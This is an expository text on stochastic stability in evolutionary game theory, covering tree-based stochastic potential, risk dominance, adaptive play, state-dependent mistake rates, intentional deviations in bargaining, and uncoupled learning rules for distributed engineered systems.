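4. Draw the trees whose points are the recurrent classes, and add up the resistances of each tree. The stochastic potential of a class is the smallest total among the trees rooted at it.
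5. The stochastically stable states are those in the classes with the smallest stochastic potential.

In the running example with one reviser at a time, the stochastic potential is 6 for all-1 and 4 for all-2. Stochastic potential measures how hard a class is to reach from elsewhere, so learning selects the class with the lowest value. It differs from the potential of the previous section and exists whether or not the game has a potential function.

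The theorem follows from the tree lemma. The weight of a tree is a product of powers of ε, so it equals ε raised to the tree's total resistance. When ε is small, the trees with the smallest total resistance outweigh all the others together. The share of time at a state therefore shrinks like ε raised to the difference between the smallest total resistance of that state's trees and the smallest for any state. As ε goes to zero, the share stays above zero only if that difference is zero. In the table above the difference is 2, which is why the ratio grows about a hundredfold each time mistakes become ten times rarer.

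We need to consider only the recurrent classes. Any state outside them can reach one without mistakes, so its arrow need not involve any, and the states within a class can also reach one another without mistakes. A state outside the classes can never be a best root. If it were, we could follow a mistake-free path from it into a recurrent class and on to a state whose arrow in the tree leaves that class. Making that state the root would give a tree with fewer mistakes, because it would remove an arrow that needs at least one mistake and add only arrows that need none.

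### Two strategies and risk dominance

The calculation for the running example works for any symmetric game with two strategies and two strict equilibria. Suppose a player loses a by being the only one to leave all-1, and b by being the only one to leave all-2. Strategy 2 is then the best reply when more than a share a/(a + b) of the others use it. In a population of N players, it takes about N × a/(a + b) mistakes to upset all-1 and N × b/(a + b) to upset all-2. All-2 is therefore harder to upset exactly when b is greater than a, which is also when it is risk-dominant. This is Kandori, Mailath and Rob's general result. *The Evolution of Conventions* has the same result for Young's own model, along with a warning that the agreement with risk dominance doesn't carry over to games in general.

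If both strategies give the same payoff against a mismatch, the equilibrium with the higher payoff is also harder to leave, so the players get the one they prefer. In the running example, strategy 2 gives 4 against a mismatch and strategy 1 gives 0, and this difference is why the two criteria favor different equilibria.

The population has to be large enough for rounding not to matter. Suppose strategy 2 is the best reply when more than 49 percent of the others use it. With ten players revising one at a time, it takes five mistakes to upset either equilibrium, so both are stochastically stable. With a hundred players, it takes 49 mistakes to upset all-1 and 51 to upset all-2, so only all-2 is stochastically stable. With just two players, uniform mistakes never select one equilibrium over the other, because one mistake upsets either, whatever the payoffs. In *Learning*, a set of lecture slides,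 Yildiz (2024) gives an example in which both players revise at once and matching gives a payoff of 2 on one strategy and 1 on the other. In the long run, each of the four outcomes, including the two mismatches, occurs a quarter of the time. Log-linear learning selects all-2 in the running example even with two players, because it makes mistakes less likely the more payoff they lose.

A larger population also widens the gap between the mistake counts, which makes the limit sharper but lengthens the wait for that many mistakes.

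Sometimes we can find the stochastically stable outcome without counting mistakes. Newton (2018) describes a condition that Marcin Pęski published in 2010. Roughly, for strategies 1 and 2, it compares any two outcomes where everybody who plays 1 in the first plays 2 in the second. If a switch to 1 in the first outcome is never more likely than a switch to 2 in the second, then all-2 is stochastically stable. The running example meets the condition under uniform mistakes. A player switches to 1 without a mistake only if at least 60 percent of the people he plays against play 1. Those same people play 2 in the second outcome, which is more than enough to make 2 his best reply.

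This argument doesn't depend on the number of players or who plays against whom, so it also covers players who interact only with their neighbours on a network. But it doesn't guarantee that all-2 is the only stochastically stable state. If everyone plays only against one central player, a single mistake by that player can lead all the others to switch, from either equilibrium to the other, so both equilibria are stochastically stable when mistakes are uniform.

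### Three strategies

In *Social Coordination and Social Change*, Young (1996) applies the tree method to a norm about who controls the property in a marriage. Each partner proposes one of three arrangements: the wife owns everything, the husband owns everything, or they own it jointly. If their proposals match, they receive the payoffs in the table; otherwise, both get nothing.

| Arrangement | Payoff to the wife | Payoff to the husband |
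|---|---|---|
| Wife owns | 5 | 1 |
| Joint ownership | 3 | 3 |
| Husband owns | 1 | 5 |

Men and women form two populations, and in every period each woman meets a randomly chosen man. People usually propose the best reply to what the other sex proposed in the previous period. Sometimes they repeat their last proposal out of inertia, and occasionally they propose something at random. Without these random proposals, the populations can settle only where everybody proposes the same arrangement, so there are three recurrent classes.

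Suppose there are 120 men and 120 women, and everyone proposes that the wife owns the property, which earns each man 1. If a share s of the women mistakenly propose that the husband owns it, a man expects 5s from proposing the same and 1 − s from staying with the norm. These are equal at s = 1/6, or 20 women. Indifferent people choose at random, so 20 mistakes are enough for all the men to switch, and the rest of the women can then follow. Moving the men to joint ownership instead takes 30 mistakes, because 3s equals 1 − s at s = 1/4. Leaving joint ownership takes 45, because men start proposing that the husband owns the property when 5s reaches 3(1 − s), at s = 3/8. The game is symmetric, so the same numbers apply with the sexes reversed.

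Nine trees have to be compared, three for each norm.

| Norm at the root | Tree | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | wife → joint, husband → joint | 30 + 30 = 60 |
| Joint | wife → husband → joint | 20 + 30 = 50 |
| Joint | husband → wife → joint | 20 + 30 = 50 |
| Wife owns | joint → wife, husband → wife | 45 + 20 = 65 |
| Wife owns | joint → husband → wife | 45 + 20 = 65 |
| Wife owns | husband → joint → wife | 30 + 45 = 75 |
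| Husband owns | joint → husband, wife → husband | 45 + 20 = 65 |
| Husband owns | joint → wife → husband | 45 + 20 = 65 |
| Husband owns | wife → joint → husband | 30 + 45 = 75 |

Joint ownership has a stochastic potential of 50 and each other norm has 65, so joint ownership is the only stochastically stable norm. Its minimum-resistance trees go from one extreme norm to the other before reaching joint ownership, so an analyst who considered only direct moves to joint ownership would miss them.

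All three norms pay a couple 6 in total. Joint ownership wins because under either extreme norm one sex has so little to lose that a few mistakes by the other make it switch. Young generalises this to games in which a mismatch pays nothing. The stable arrangements in these games are always efficient, meaning no alternative gives every group more. They also come close to maximising the payoff of the least satisfied group, once each group's payoffs are scaled so that its best arrangement pays 1. The theorem doesn't cover the running example, because there a player on strategy 2 earns 4 even in a mismatch.

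The result does depend on the assumption that all mistakes are equally likely. The 20 women who overturn the norm that the wife owns the property do so by proposing the arrangement that gives them the lowest payoff, and the model treats this as no less likely than any other mistake.

### Adaptive play

The ten-player calculation assumes that players know what everyone else is doing. *The Evolution of Conventions* assumes they know much less, in a model Young called adaptive play. In each period, one person from each of several large groups, such as buyers and sellers, plays the game. Each player looks at a random sample of k of the last m plays and picks a best reply to how the other groups behaved in that sample. The state of the process is the record of the last m plays. A convention is a state in which all m plays are the same strict equilibrium, so every possible sample supports playing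 that equilibrium again.

In a later survey, *The Evolution of Social Norms* (2015), Young lists what this assumes about people. They have limited information, usually choose the best reply to it, and sometimes deviate because they are inattentive, are experimenting, hold odd beliefs or have motives that nobody else can see. They don't try to steer the process. Young thinks this last assumption is reasonable in large populations but not in a small village or profession, where a prominent person might change a norm on purpose.

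In the running example with samples of nine, strategy 2 is the best reply if at least four of the sampled opponents played it. Four mistakes on one side of the game therefore upset the convention of playing 1, if players on the other side happen to sample all four. Upsetting the convention of playing 2 takes six mistakes. These counts depend on the size of the sample but not on the size of the population.

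This works only if the sample is incomplete. Bokrantz (2010), in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*, recounts Young's example of two players who each choose whether to yield. If exactly one yields, that player gets 1 and the other gets √2. Otherwise, both get nothing. Suppose both players look at the whole record, and in every recorded play they made the same choice. Because they see identical histories, they keep making the same choice as each other and never coordinate. The irrational payoff rules out ties that might break the pattern. With random samples, the players will sooner or later see different plays and choose differently.

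The selection of the risk-dominant equilibrium also depends on each mistake counting only once in a sample. Bokrantz describes a variant by Sjaak Hurkens in which a player may draw the same past play several times, so a single mistake can fill a whole sample. In a game of the same type as the running example, one mistake is then enough to upset either convention, and both are stochastically stable.

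The theory also predicts that a population will keep one convention for a long time and then change quickly. Isolated mistakes have no lasting effect, but once enough of them coincide, everyone else's best replies complete the change. Young compares this with foot binding in China, which was the norm for many centuries and then disappeared almost entirely within a generation. The comparison fits the model, although many other theories of social change also predict sudden shifts.

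### Learning without a potential

Young proved that adaptive play without mistakes reaches a convention in every weakly acyclic game if the sample is small enough relative to the memory. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every outcome, some sequence of best replies by one player at a time leads to a strict equilibrium, even if other sequences cycle.

That is weaker than having a potential. In the following game, each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

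| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Row plays C | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both players start on A, the column player gains 1 by moving to B, the row player gains 1 by following, the column player gains 1 by returning to A, and the row player gains 1 by following again. These four improvements form a cycle, so the game has no potential of any kind. But the column player's best reply to B is C, and the row player's best reply to C is also C. Best replies therefore lead from both on A to both on C, the only strict equilibrium, in four steps, and they lead there from every other outcome in fewer.

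The proof of convergence shows that random sampling can send players down such a path. With positive probability, the players draw samples that make them repeat an outcome k times in a row. One player can then draw this run as their sample and move to a best reply, while the others keep drawing the older plays that led them to their current strategies. Repeating this process takes the players to a strict equilibrium, and from there to a convention. Because this can happen from any state, there are a number M and a probability p > 0 such that, wherever they start, the players reach a convention within M periods with probability at least p. The chance that they still haven't done so after rM periods is at most (1 − p)^r, which goes to zero as r grows. Young's condition on the sample is k ≤ m/(L + 2), where L is the length of the shortest best-reply path to a strict equilibrium from the outcome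 that is farthest from one. In the game above L is 4, so the players may sample at most a sixth of the record.

According to the summary of the model in *Coalitional stochastic stability* (Newton, 2008), players reach a convention if the game is weakly acyclic and the sample is small. Not every game meets these conditions. Bokrantz reports that Young built a two-player game with a cycle of twelve best replies, in which adaptive play can fail to settle even though a strict equilibrium exists. The tree theorem still applies to such games, with the cycle as one of the recurrent classes.

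The marriage game has several equilibria but no exact potential. Suppose both partners propose that the wife owns the property. She switches to joint ownership and loses 5, he follows and gains 3, she switches back and loses 3, and he switches back and gains 1. These changes sum to −4, so the game fails Monderer and Shapley's test, which requires a sum of zero. The formula for log-linear learning therefore doesn't apply, but the tree method still finds the long-run norm by comparing nine small sums.

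The method also requires little information about the mistakes. As in the two-state chain, constant factors in their probabilities don't affect which states are stochastically stable. An analyst doesn't need to know which wrong strategy people tend to pick or how often they repeat their previous choice out of inertia. People at one equilibrium can even make mistakes several times as often as people at the other without changing the result, provided the ratio stays fixed as mistakes become rarer.

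But this robustness holds only in the limit as mistakes become rare. Suppose ten players in the running example revise one at a time, and the probability of a mistake is ε when strategy 1 is the best reply and 5ε when strategy 2 is. It still takes six mistakes to upset all-2 and four to upset all-1, so all-2 remains the only stochastically stable state. However, each of the six mistakes is now five times as likely, which divides the ratio of time at all-2 to time at all-1 by more than 15,000. When ε is 0.1 percent, the population spends about 62 times as long at all-2 as at all-1. When ε is 1 percent, it spends about twice as long at all-1 as at all-2.

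## The case that mistake rates decide the outcome

Counting mistakes is enough to predict which equilibrium is selected only if mistakes are about equally likely in every state. Bergin and Lipman let the probability of a mistake depend on the population's current state, and found that either equilibrium can then be selected.

### Different rates in the two basins

Suppose all ten players of the running example revise in every period, so it takes four mistakes to upset all-1 and seven to upset all-2. Each player makes a mistake with probability ε in the basin of all-2 and ε^c in the basin of all-1. The exponent c is greater than 1 if players are more careful, or less adventurous, in the basin of all-1.

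The chance of four mistakes at all-1 is now about 210ε^(4c), and the chance of seven at all-2 is still about 120ε⁷, so the resistances are 4c and 7. The only stochastically stable state is still all-2 if c is less than 7/4, but it is all-1 if c is greater. At exactly 7/4, both states keep a positive share of the time, about 36 percent for all-1. Bergin and Lipman note that multiplying the mistake rate at all-1 by a constant can then produce any other split. For example, halving it raises all-1's share to 90 percent.

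The exponent needed to reverse the result is smaller in a larger population. With a hundred players, the mistake counts are 40 and 61, so the threshold is 1.525. As the population grows, the threshold approaches 3/2, the ratio of the 60 percent of players who must err at all-2 to the 40 percent who must err at all-1.

As before, a constant factor between the two mistake rates doesn't affect which state is stochastically stable, but a different exponent can. Under one rule, mistakes in the basin of all-1 are a hundred times rarer at every noise level. Under another, their rate is ε² instead of ε, so they are a hundred times rarer when ε is 1 percent and a thousand times rarer when ε is 0.1 percent. The table shows the share of time the population spends in the basin of all-1 under each rule.

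| ε | Mistake rate ε/100 near all-1 | Mistake rate ε² near all-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 99.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.006% | 99.98% |

The two rules are identical when ε is 1 percent, so someone who observed people's mistakes only at that noise level couldn't tell which rule they were following. In the limit, however, one rule selects all-2 and the other selects all-1.

Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, illustrates the objection with 101 players, 40 of whom must err to upset the payoff-dominant equilibrium and 60 to upset the risk-dominant one. He supposes that players at the risk-dominant equilibrium are dissatisfied and make mistakes "twice as often". Doubling the rate would not change which equilibrium is selected as the rate goes to zero. But his calculation uses a rate of ε at the risk-dominant equilibrium and ε² at the payoff-dominant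 one. Each of the 40 mistakes then counts double, the comparison becomes 80 against 60, and the payoff-dominant equilibrium is selected.

### The general theorem

Bergin and Lipman's theorem covers any learning process with finitely many states. Let P be its transition matrix without mistakes. Each state i has its own mistake rate εᵢ, and M(ε) is the transition matrix when the list of rates is ε. They assume that:

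- M(ε) changes continuously with the rates, and M(0) = P
- every state can lead to every other if all the rates are positive
- the probabilities of moving out of state i depend on εᵢ but not on the other rates.

The theorem is that, for every stationary distribution q of P, there is a sequence of positive mistake rates, shrinking to zero, along which the stationary distribution of M(ε) converges to q. This holds whatever players do when they err, whether they pick a strategy at random or always pick the wrong one.

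Conversely, as the rates go to zero, the stationary distribution can only approach a stationary distribution of P. In the running example, mistakes can therefore divide the population's time between all-1 and all-2 in any proportion, but the share of time it spends in between must go to zero. If learning without mistakes has a recurrent class in which play cycles, mistake rates can change how much time the population spends in the cycle, but not how it divides that time among the cycle's states.

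In the ten-player example, the proof uses one mistake rate in the basin of all-1 and another in the basin of all-2, with the two adding up to 1 percent. The population spends almost no time at all-1 if nearly all of this total goes to the basin of all-1, and almost all its time at all-1 if nearly all goes to the basin of all-2. The share of time at all-1 changes continuously between these extremes, so it takes every value in between. It is one half, for example, when the rates are about 0.026 percent near all-1 and 0.974 percent near all-2. The same argument works for any smaller total, so the rates can shrink to zero while the split stays the same.

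With three recurrent classes, each a single state, a division of the total among them is a point in a triangle. So are the resulting long-run shares of time, once we split the small amount of time spent elsewhere evenly among the three. We want to show that G, the function from divisions to shares, reaches every point in the triangle.

On the edge of the triangle, at least one class has a mistake rate of zero. The population never leaves such a class, so every class with a positive rate ends up with a share of zero. G therefore sends each point on the edge to some other point on the edge. Suppose G misses some point b inside the triangle. For each x, the straight line from b through G(x) continues to a point on the edge. Sending x to that point gives a continuous function from the triangle to its edge, so by a fixed-point theorem it sends some point on the edge to itself. Because G(x) is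 already on the edge when x is, G must also send this point to itself, which contradicts the fact that G moves every point on the edge. The same argument works for any number of classes. Bergin and Lipman use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem because G can take a whole set of values on the edge, where two classes may both have a rate of zero.

This proves that suitable rates exist, but it doesn't show that real people have them.

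### Why rates might differ

Bergin and Lipman's first reason is that players have less to gain from experimenting at all-1 than at all-2. They add that people probably experiment less as they gain experience. They cite a similar result of Blume's, that if the mistake rate in a state falls quickly with repeated visits, the states the population happens to visit early become hard to leave, and several long-run outcomes are possible. If mistakes are errors of calculation, they should be more common in complicated situations. Players may also follow their best replies more reliably where the better strategy is more obvious or has a much higher payoff.

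Bergin and Lipman don't claim that any of these accounts is right. They also mention the opposite view, that mistakes are pure noise and should be equally likely in every state. They argue that choosing between these views requires a model of why people make mistakes.

State-dependent rates also make it harder to find the easiest way out of a basin. Norman (2003), in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, shows that the most likely path may no longer be one direct jump. Suppose the ten players have a mistake rate of ε² when everyone plays 1, but ε in every other state. A direct jump from all-1 has resistance 8. But a single mistake, with resistance 2, takes the population to a state where four more mistakes have a total resistance of only 4. The whole path has resistance 6, which is less than the 7 needed to leave all-2, so all-2 is stochastically stable again. A low mistake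 rate at all-1 protects it much less if one mistake is enough to raise everyone's rate. Norman finds the most likely path with a standard shortest-path algorithm, which treats minus the logarithm of each move's probability as a distance.

### Mistakes that are costly to avoid

Van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, provide a model of why people make mistakes. Players have to make an effort to avoid them. Each player chooses an intended strategy and a probability ε of slipping, in which case chance picks the strategy instead. Keeping the probability at ε costs the player δv(ε), where v rises without limit as ε goes to zero and δ measures how much effort matters compared with the payoffs. The player reduces ε until the extra effort is no longer worthwhile, which happens when

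−v′(ε) = L/δ,

where L is the average payoff loss from a slip. For example, if v(ε) = ε − ln ε, the solution is ε = δ/(δ + L).

In the running example, suppose a player who slips is equally likely to pick either strategy. A slip then lowers the player's payoff by 2 on average at all-1 and by 3 at all-2. If δ is 0.01, players slip 0.50 percent of the time at all-1 and 0.33 percent at all-2. The ratio of these rates approaches 3/2 as δ goes to zero. Because the rates differ only by a constant factor in the limit, all-2 remains the stochastically stable state.

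Similar reasoning applies to every symmetric game with two strategies and two strict equilibria. The risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin because players lose more by deviating from it. That larger loss also makes them take more care there, so each mistake is less likely and the basin is deeper as well.

This is the opposite of what Bergin and Lipman suggested about experiments, because their players respond to how much they are earning, while van Damme and Weibull's respond to how much they would lose by switching. All-1 has the higher payoff (8 against 6), but players lose more by switching away from all-2 (6 against 4). Kolstad (2005), in *Evolution With Endogenous Mutations*, argues that risk dominance returns in van Damme and Weibull's model because players consider payoff losses when choosing their mistake rates, and that control costs alone would not restore it.

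Even if mistakes depend on payoff levels, the result doesn't necessarily change. Suppose the mistake rate in each basin is exp(−w/τ), where w is what everyone earns at that basin's equilibrium and τ is the noise level. The exponent c is then 8/6 = 4/3, which is below 3/2, so the population still ends up at all-2. But if we add 4 to both payoffs against an opponent who plays 1, strategy 1 earns 12 against that opponent and strategy 2 earns 8. The payoff differences between the strategies are unchanged, but c is now 12/6 = 2, and all-1 is stochastically stable.

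Van Damme and Weibull also extend Young's results for adaptive play to their model under two conditions. One is that multiplying the loss from a mistake by some factor can't make the mistake infinitely rarer as δ goes to zero. Their assumption that eliminating mistakes has an infinite control cost nearly guarantees this, because the cost would be finite if mistakes with larger losses became infinitely rarer. Under logit choice they do become infinitely rarer, and the control cost is finite. *Control costs and potential for spatial games* (2002) uses van Damme and Weibull's approach to derive logit-like rules for games on networks.

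Van Damme and Weibull give an example of what can go wrong without this condition. If both players choose A, the row player gets 5 and the column player gets 1. If both choose B, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, both get nothing. Both choosing A is risk-dominant, but the column player loses only 1 by leaving it, less than any other loss at the two equilibria. With samples of 21 plays, it takes 15 mistakes by column players to upset A, and six to upset B. Suppose that a mistake that loses 1 has probability ε, but one that loses 2 or more has probability ε³ or less. The 15 mistakes then have a resistance of 15 and the six have a resistance of at least 18, so A is easier to upset and B is selected. Van Damme and Weibull construct a cost function for which this happens at some values of δ but not at others, however small δ becomes, so the population's long-run shares never settle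 on a limit.

The second condition is that different groups must find it similarly hard to avoid mistakes. Suppose matching on one strategy pays the row player 2 and the column player 1, matching on the other pays 1 and 2, and a mismatch pays nothing. If only column players make mistakes, upsetting the row players' favourite equilibrium takes mistakes in two thirds of a sample, while upsetting the column players' favourite takes one third. Learning therefore selects the equilibrium favoured by the row players, who never make mistakes.

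Van Damme and Weibull assume that players work out the best mistake probability for every situation without effort. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption about rationality, but argue that the result should also hold for less rational players, at least in two-strategy coordination games, because control costs only deepen a basin that is already larger.

Adding one strategy that nobody should ever play can still reverse the selection, according to an argument by Kim and Wong that Weidenholzer recounts. In the running example, let strategy 3 earn −150 against everything, and let strategy 1 earn −50 and strategy 2 earn −100 against strategy 3. If one of ten players at all-2 mistakenly plays 3, each of the others would earn a total of −50 from strategy 1 and −52 from strategy 2, so they switch to 1 and the population goes to all-1. A single mistake is now enough to upset all-2, while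 upsetting all-1 still takes four. Under van Damme and Weibull's conditions, a player who slips still picks 3 with some fixed probability, so in the limit this mistake is no harder to make than any other.

### Neighbours and large populations

Another reply keeps the mistake rates the same and changes who plays whom. Suppose the players in the running example stand in a circle, and each plays only against the two people next to them. Starting from all-1, one player chooses 2 by mistake. Half of each neighbour's opponents now play 2, which is above the 40 percent threshold for switching, so both neighbours want to switch. If they revise before the first player switches back, strategy 2 can spread around the whole circle without another mistake.

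Going the other way is much harder. Two adjacent players who both use strategy 2 never want to switch, because each is half of the other's opponents, and their neighbours want to join them. To upset all-2, mistakes must break up every such pair, which takes at least 50 mistakes in a circle of 100. The exponent c would therefore have to be at least 50 for all-1 to be stochastically stable, compared with about 1.5 when everyone plays everyone. With 1,000 players, it would have to be at least 500. In Weidenholzer's more general version, where each player has k neighbours on each side, k mistakes are enough to upset all-1, while upsetting all-2 takes at least N/(k + 1) mistakes in a population of N, ignoring rounding.

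Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi prove in *Contagion and State Dependent Mutations* that, for any given pattern of state-dependent mistakes in local interaction games, only the risk-dominant equilibrium is stochastically stable once the population is large enough. They attribute this to contagion, in which the risk-dominant strategy spreads from a small group, and cohesion, which lets a group keep using it.

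This doesn't contradict Bergin and Lipman's theorem, because they fix the population and choose the mistake rates to suit it, whereas Lee and colleagues fix the pattern of mistakes and let the population grow. If c is 60, for example, one mistake at all-1 has a higher resistance than 50 mistakes at all-2, so the minimum of 50 no longer guarantees that all-2 wins in a circle of 100. But an exponent of 60 is hard to believe, because a mistake rate of 10 percent at all-2 would mean a rate of 10⁻⁶⁰ at all-1.

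The reply is therefore convincing for games on a circle with a risk-dominant strategy, but it doesn't justify using the same prediction in a population where everyone plays everyone. Weidenholzer also warns that with three strategies, the two kinds of interaction can lead to different equilibria even when mistakes are uniform. This can happen if no strategy is the unique best reply whenever at least half of one's opponents use it.

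### Departures by those who stand to gain

In *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play*, Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2009) keep the idea that people depart from a convention for a reason. Players who don't choose a best reply try only strategies that would give them more if enough others did the same. Workers might refuse a contract that gives most of the gains to their employer, but they wouldn't ask for a worse one by accident.

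This rule reverses the result in the running example. Nobody can gain by leaving all-1, so the population never leaves it, while players at all-2 occasionally try strategy 1. The rule amounts to Bergin and Lipman's example with an infinitely large exponent. If players also make a few accidental mistakes at all-1, the result again depends on how quickly those mistakes become rare compared with the deliberate departures from all-2.

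Naidu and colleagues focus mainly on games where the two sides want different conventions. In their example, two groups, which we can call workers and employers, choose among three contracts and get nothing if their choices don't match.

| Contract | Workers' payoff | Employers' payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for employers | 5 | 60 | 300 |
| Middle | 12 | 20 | 240 |
| Best for workers | 36 | 1 | 36 |

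With uniform mistakes, the middle contract is stochastically stable. The path to it from the employers' favourite that takes the fewest mistakes goes through the workers' favourite. If 12 percent of employers propose the workers' favourite by mistake, workers follow, since they could earn 36 instead of 5. If 5 percent of workers then propose the middle contract by mistake, employers follow. In both steps, the group that loses from the change makes the mistakes.

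When departures are deliberate, the group that wants a change has to hold out until the other side gives in. To move from the middle contract to the employers' favourite, 71 percent of employers must hold out before workers will accept 5 instead of 12. Moving from the workers' favourite to the middle contract takes 75 percent of employers. These shares add up to 1.46, the smallest total for any tree, while the best tree leading to the middle contract totals 1.50. The employers' favourite is therefore selected.

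More generally, when the two groups are the same size, deliberate departures in these contract games select the Nash bargaining solution, the contract with the highest product of payoffs. Uniform mistakes select the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the contract that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. In the middle contract, that fraction is a third.

The choice between the two rules doesn't always matter. In the marriage game of the previous section, joint ownership has the highest product (9, against 5 for each of the other norms), so it is selected under both rules, but for different reasons. The smallest tree requires 150 deliberate departures, compared with 50 uniform mistakes, and every deliberate departure comes from somebody who would benefit from the change.

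The two rules also differ in which groups are favored. With uniform mistakes, a group's own mistakes tend to make it lose the convention it prefers, as in van Damme and Weibull's example of the group that never errs. With deliberate departures, a group does better if its members depart more often, and also if it is smaller, because any given fraction of a small group is more likely to depart by chance.

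Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017), in *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions*, use this to explain why unequal conventions can last a long time even when they are inefficient and no law enforces them. Suppose an unequal convention pays the rich 4 and the poor 1, while an equal one pays everyone 3. The equal convention is risk-dominant and has the larger total payoff. With deliberate departures, 4/7 of the poor must reject the unequal convention before the rich give in, while 3/4 of the rich must reject the equal one before the poor give in. If there are 100 rich people, 75 must depart to end the equal convention. Once there are more than about 131 poor people, more than 75 of the poor must depart to end the unequal convention, so it is stochastically stable. Uniform mistakes would still select the equal convention for any larger number of poor people, because 25 mistakes by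 the rich are enough to end the unequal one.

Hwang and colleagues let departures from a convention range from purely accidental to fully deliberate, and the unequal convention wins only if departures are deliberate enough and the poor are numerous enough. The result also depends on people deciding independently, which makes it hard for a large group to reach the critical fraction by chance. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real acts of defiance are probably correlated. If the poor can coordinate through a union or a boycott, their numbers are much less of a disadvantage.

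## The case for designing the learning rule

Bergin and Lipman's theorem makes it hard to predict which equilibrium people will reach, because mistake rates are hard to observe. But engineers who program machines can choose the mistake rates, and through them the equilibrium, even in games without a potential.

The theorem doesn't show them how, though, because its mistake rates depend on which basin of attraction the whole population is in, and a single machine may be unable to detect that. Practical rules instead tie each player's rate of experimenting to something that player can observe, usually its own payoff.

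### Players who see only their own payoffs

*Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) uses wind farms as its example. Turbines affect one another's output, so if each maximises its own power, the farm can produce much less than it is capable of. An engineer who understood these interactions could solve this by giving each turbine a payoff equal to the farm's total power when that turbine runs minus the total when it doesn't. Changing a turbine's setting affects only the first total, so the turbine's payoff changes by exactly as much as the farm's power does. Total power is then an exact potential, and log-linear learning maximises it.

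But engineers understand the aerodynamics too poorly to calculate these payoffs, and each turbine has data only on its own settings and power output. Researchers call a learning rule completely uncoupled if it uses only this kind of information.

In the rule of Marden and colleagues, each player is either content or discontent and has a benchmark, which is an action and the payoff it expects from that action. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A content player repeats its benchmark action, except that with a small probability ε^c it tries another. If its action and payoff both match the benchmark, nothing changes. Otherwise, it accepts the new action and payoff as its benchmark with probability ε^(1−u), where u is the new payoff, and becomes discontent if it doesn't. A discontent player picks actions at random and accepts each one with the same probability, becoming content when it does. Players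 are therefore more likely to accept an action when its payoff is higher.

When ε is zero, play eventually settles into one of two kinds of recurrent class. Either every player is content and gets the payoff it expects, or every player is discontent and keeps searching. A mix of content and discontent players can't last, because the discontent players eventually take actions that change a content player's payoff, which makes that player discontent too.

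One experiment is enough to make everybody discontent, so leaving any content state has resistance c. Players settle on an outcome only if each of them accepts their payoff there, which has resistance one minus that payoff. The acceptance probabilities multiply, so these resistances add up to n − W, where n is the number of players and W is their total payoff. In the minimum-resistance tree rooted at a content state, every other content state leads to the discontent class, which leads to the root. These trees all have the same number of exits from content states, so they differ only in the resistance of settling at the root. That resistance is lowest when W is highest, so the rule selects the outcome with the highest total payoff.

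Suppose two players use this rule in the running example, with the payoffs divided by 10 and c equal to 2.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Resistance of settling there | Stochastic potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-1 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| All-2 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| Either mismatch | 0 and 0.4 | 1.6 | 7.6 |
| Both discontent | – | – | 8 |

All-1 has the lowest stochastic potential, so the rule selects it, whereas log-linear learning selects all-2. The size of each basin of attraction no longer matters, because one experiment is enough to leave any outcome.

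The selected outcome needn't be an equilibrium. Marden and colleagues give an example in which two players each cooperate or defect. They get 1/2 each if both cooperate and 1/3 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2/3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always gives a player more, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. But the resistance of settling is 1 at mutual cooperation and 4/3 at every other outcome, so the players cooperate most of the time. The gain from defecting has no effect, because leaving an outcome has resistance c whether or not a player would gain by it.

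The rule works only if no group of players is immune to what the others do. Marden and colleagues give an example in which one player's payoff depends only on its own action. That player earns 1/2 from A and 1/4 from B. The other player earns 1/4 if both choose A, 3/4 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. The total is highest when both choose B, but both choosing A is stochastically stable. The second player's discontent can't affect the first player, who settles on A because it gives a higher payoff.

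### Restricting the choice to equilibria

Some designers want the best outcome that no player has a reason to leave, which may not be the best outcome overall. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (2026) tests its rule on a randomly drawn game with 2,187 outcomes and three pure equilibria, and the outcome with the highest total payoff isn't one of the three.

In *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, Pradelski and Young (2010) designed a completely uncoupled rule that selects the pure equilibrium with the highest total payoff. A content player experiments with probability ε. It keeps a new action only if the action pays more, and then only with probability ε^G, where G is smaller for larger gains. If a player's payoff changes when it hasn't experimented, it becomes hopeful if the payoff rose or watchful if it fell, and waits another period.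 If the payoff is still higher in the next period, the player becomes content with a higher benchmark. If it is still lower, the player becomes discontent, searches at random, and settles with probability ε^F, where F is smaller for higher payoffs.

*Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games* (2025) notes that the hopeful and watchful moods allow such rules to identify Nash equilibria. At an equilibrium, a player who experiments doesn't gain and goes back to its old action, and the others ignore a change that lasts one period. Disturbing them takes two experiments, for example by one player twice in a row, so leaving an equilibrium has resistance 2. At any other outcome, some player can gain by experimenting, so leaving has resistance 1 + G, which is less than 1.5 because Pradelski and Young require G to be below 1/2.

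We can apply this rule to the running example with F = 0.2 − 0.02u for a payoff of u and G = 0.45 − 0.05g for a gain of g. Leaving either equilibrium has resistance 2, and leaving either mismatch has resistance 1.15. Settling has resistance 0.08 at all-1 and 0.16 at all-2. The stochastic potential is therefore 4.38 for all-1 and 4.46 for all-2, so the rule selects all-1. In the game where players cooperate or defect, the rule selects mutual defection because that is the only equilibrium.

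Pradelski and Young also find that if there is no pure equilibrium, the rule trades off the total payoff against the most that any player could gain by switching alone. In their example, the four outcomes have total payoffs of 60, 47, 40 and 30, and the largest gains from switching are 10, 6, 10 and 3. The rule selects the first outcome if G falls less than 3.25 times as steeply as F, the second if the ratio is between 3.25 and about 5.7, and the last if the ratio is higher. A designer can therefore decide how much total payoff to give up for stability.

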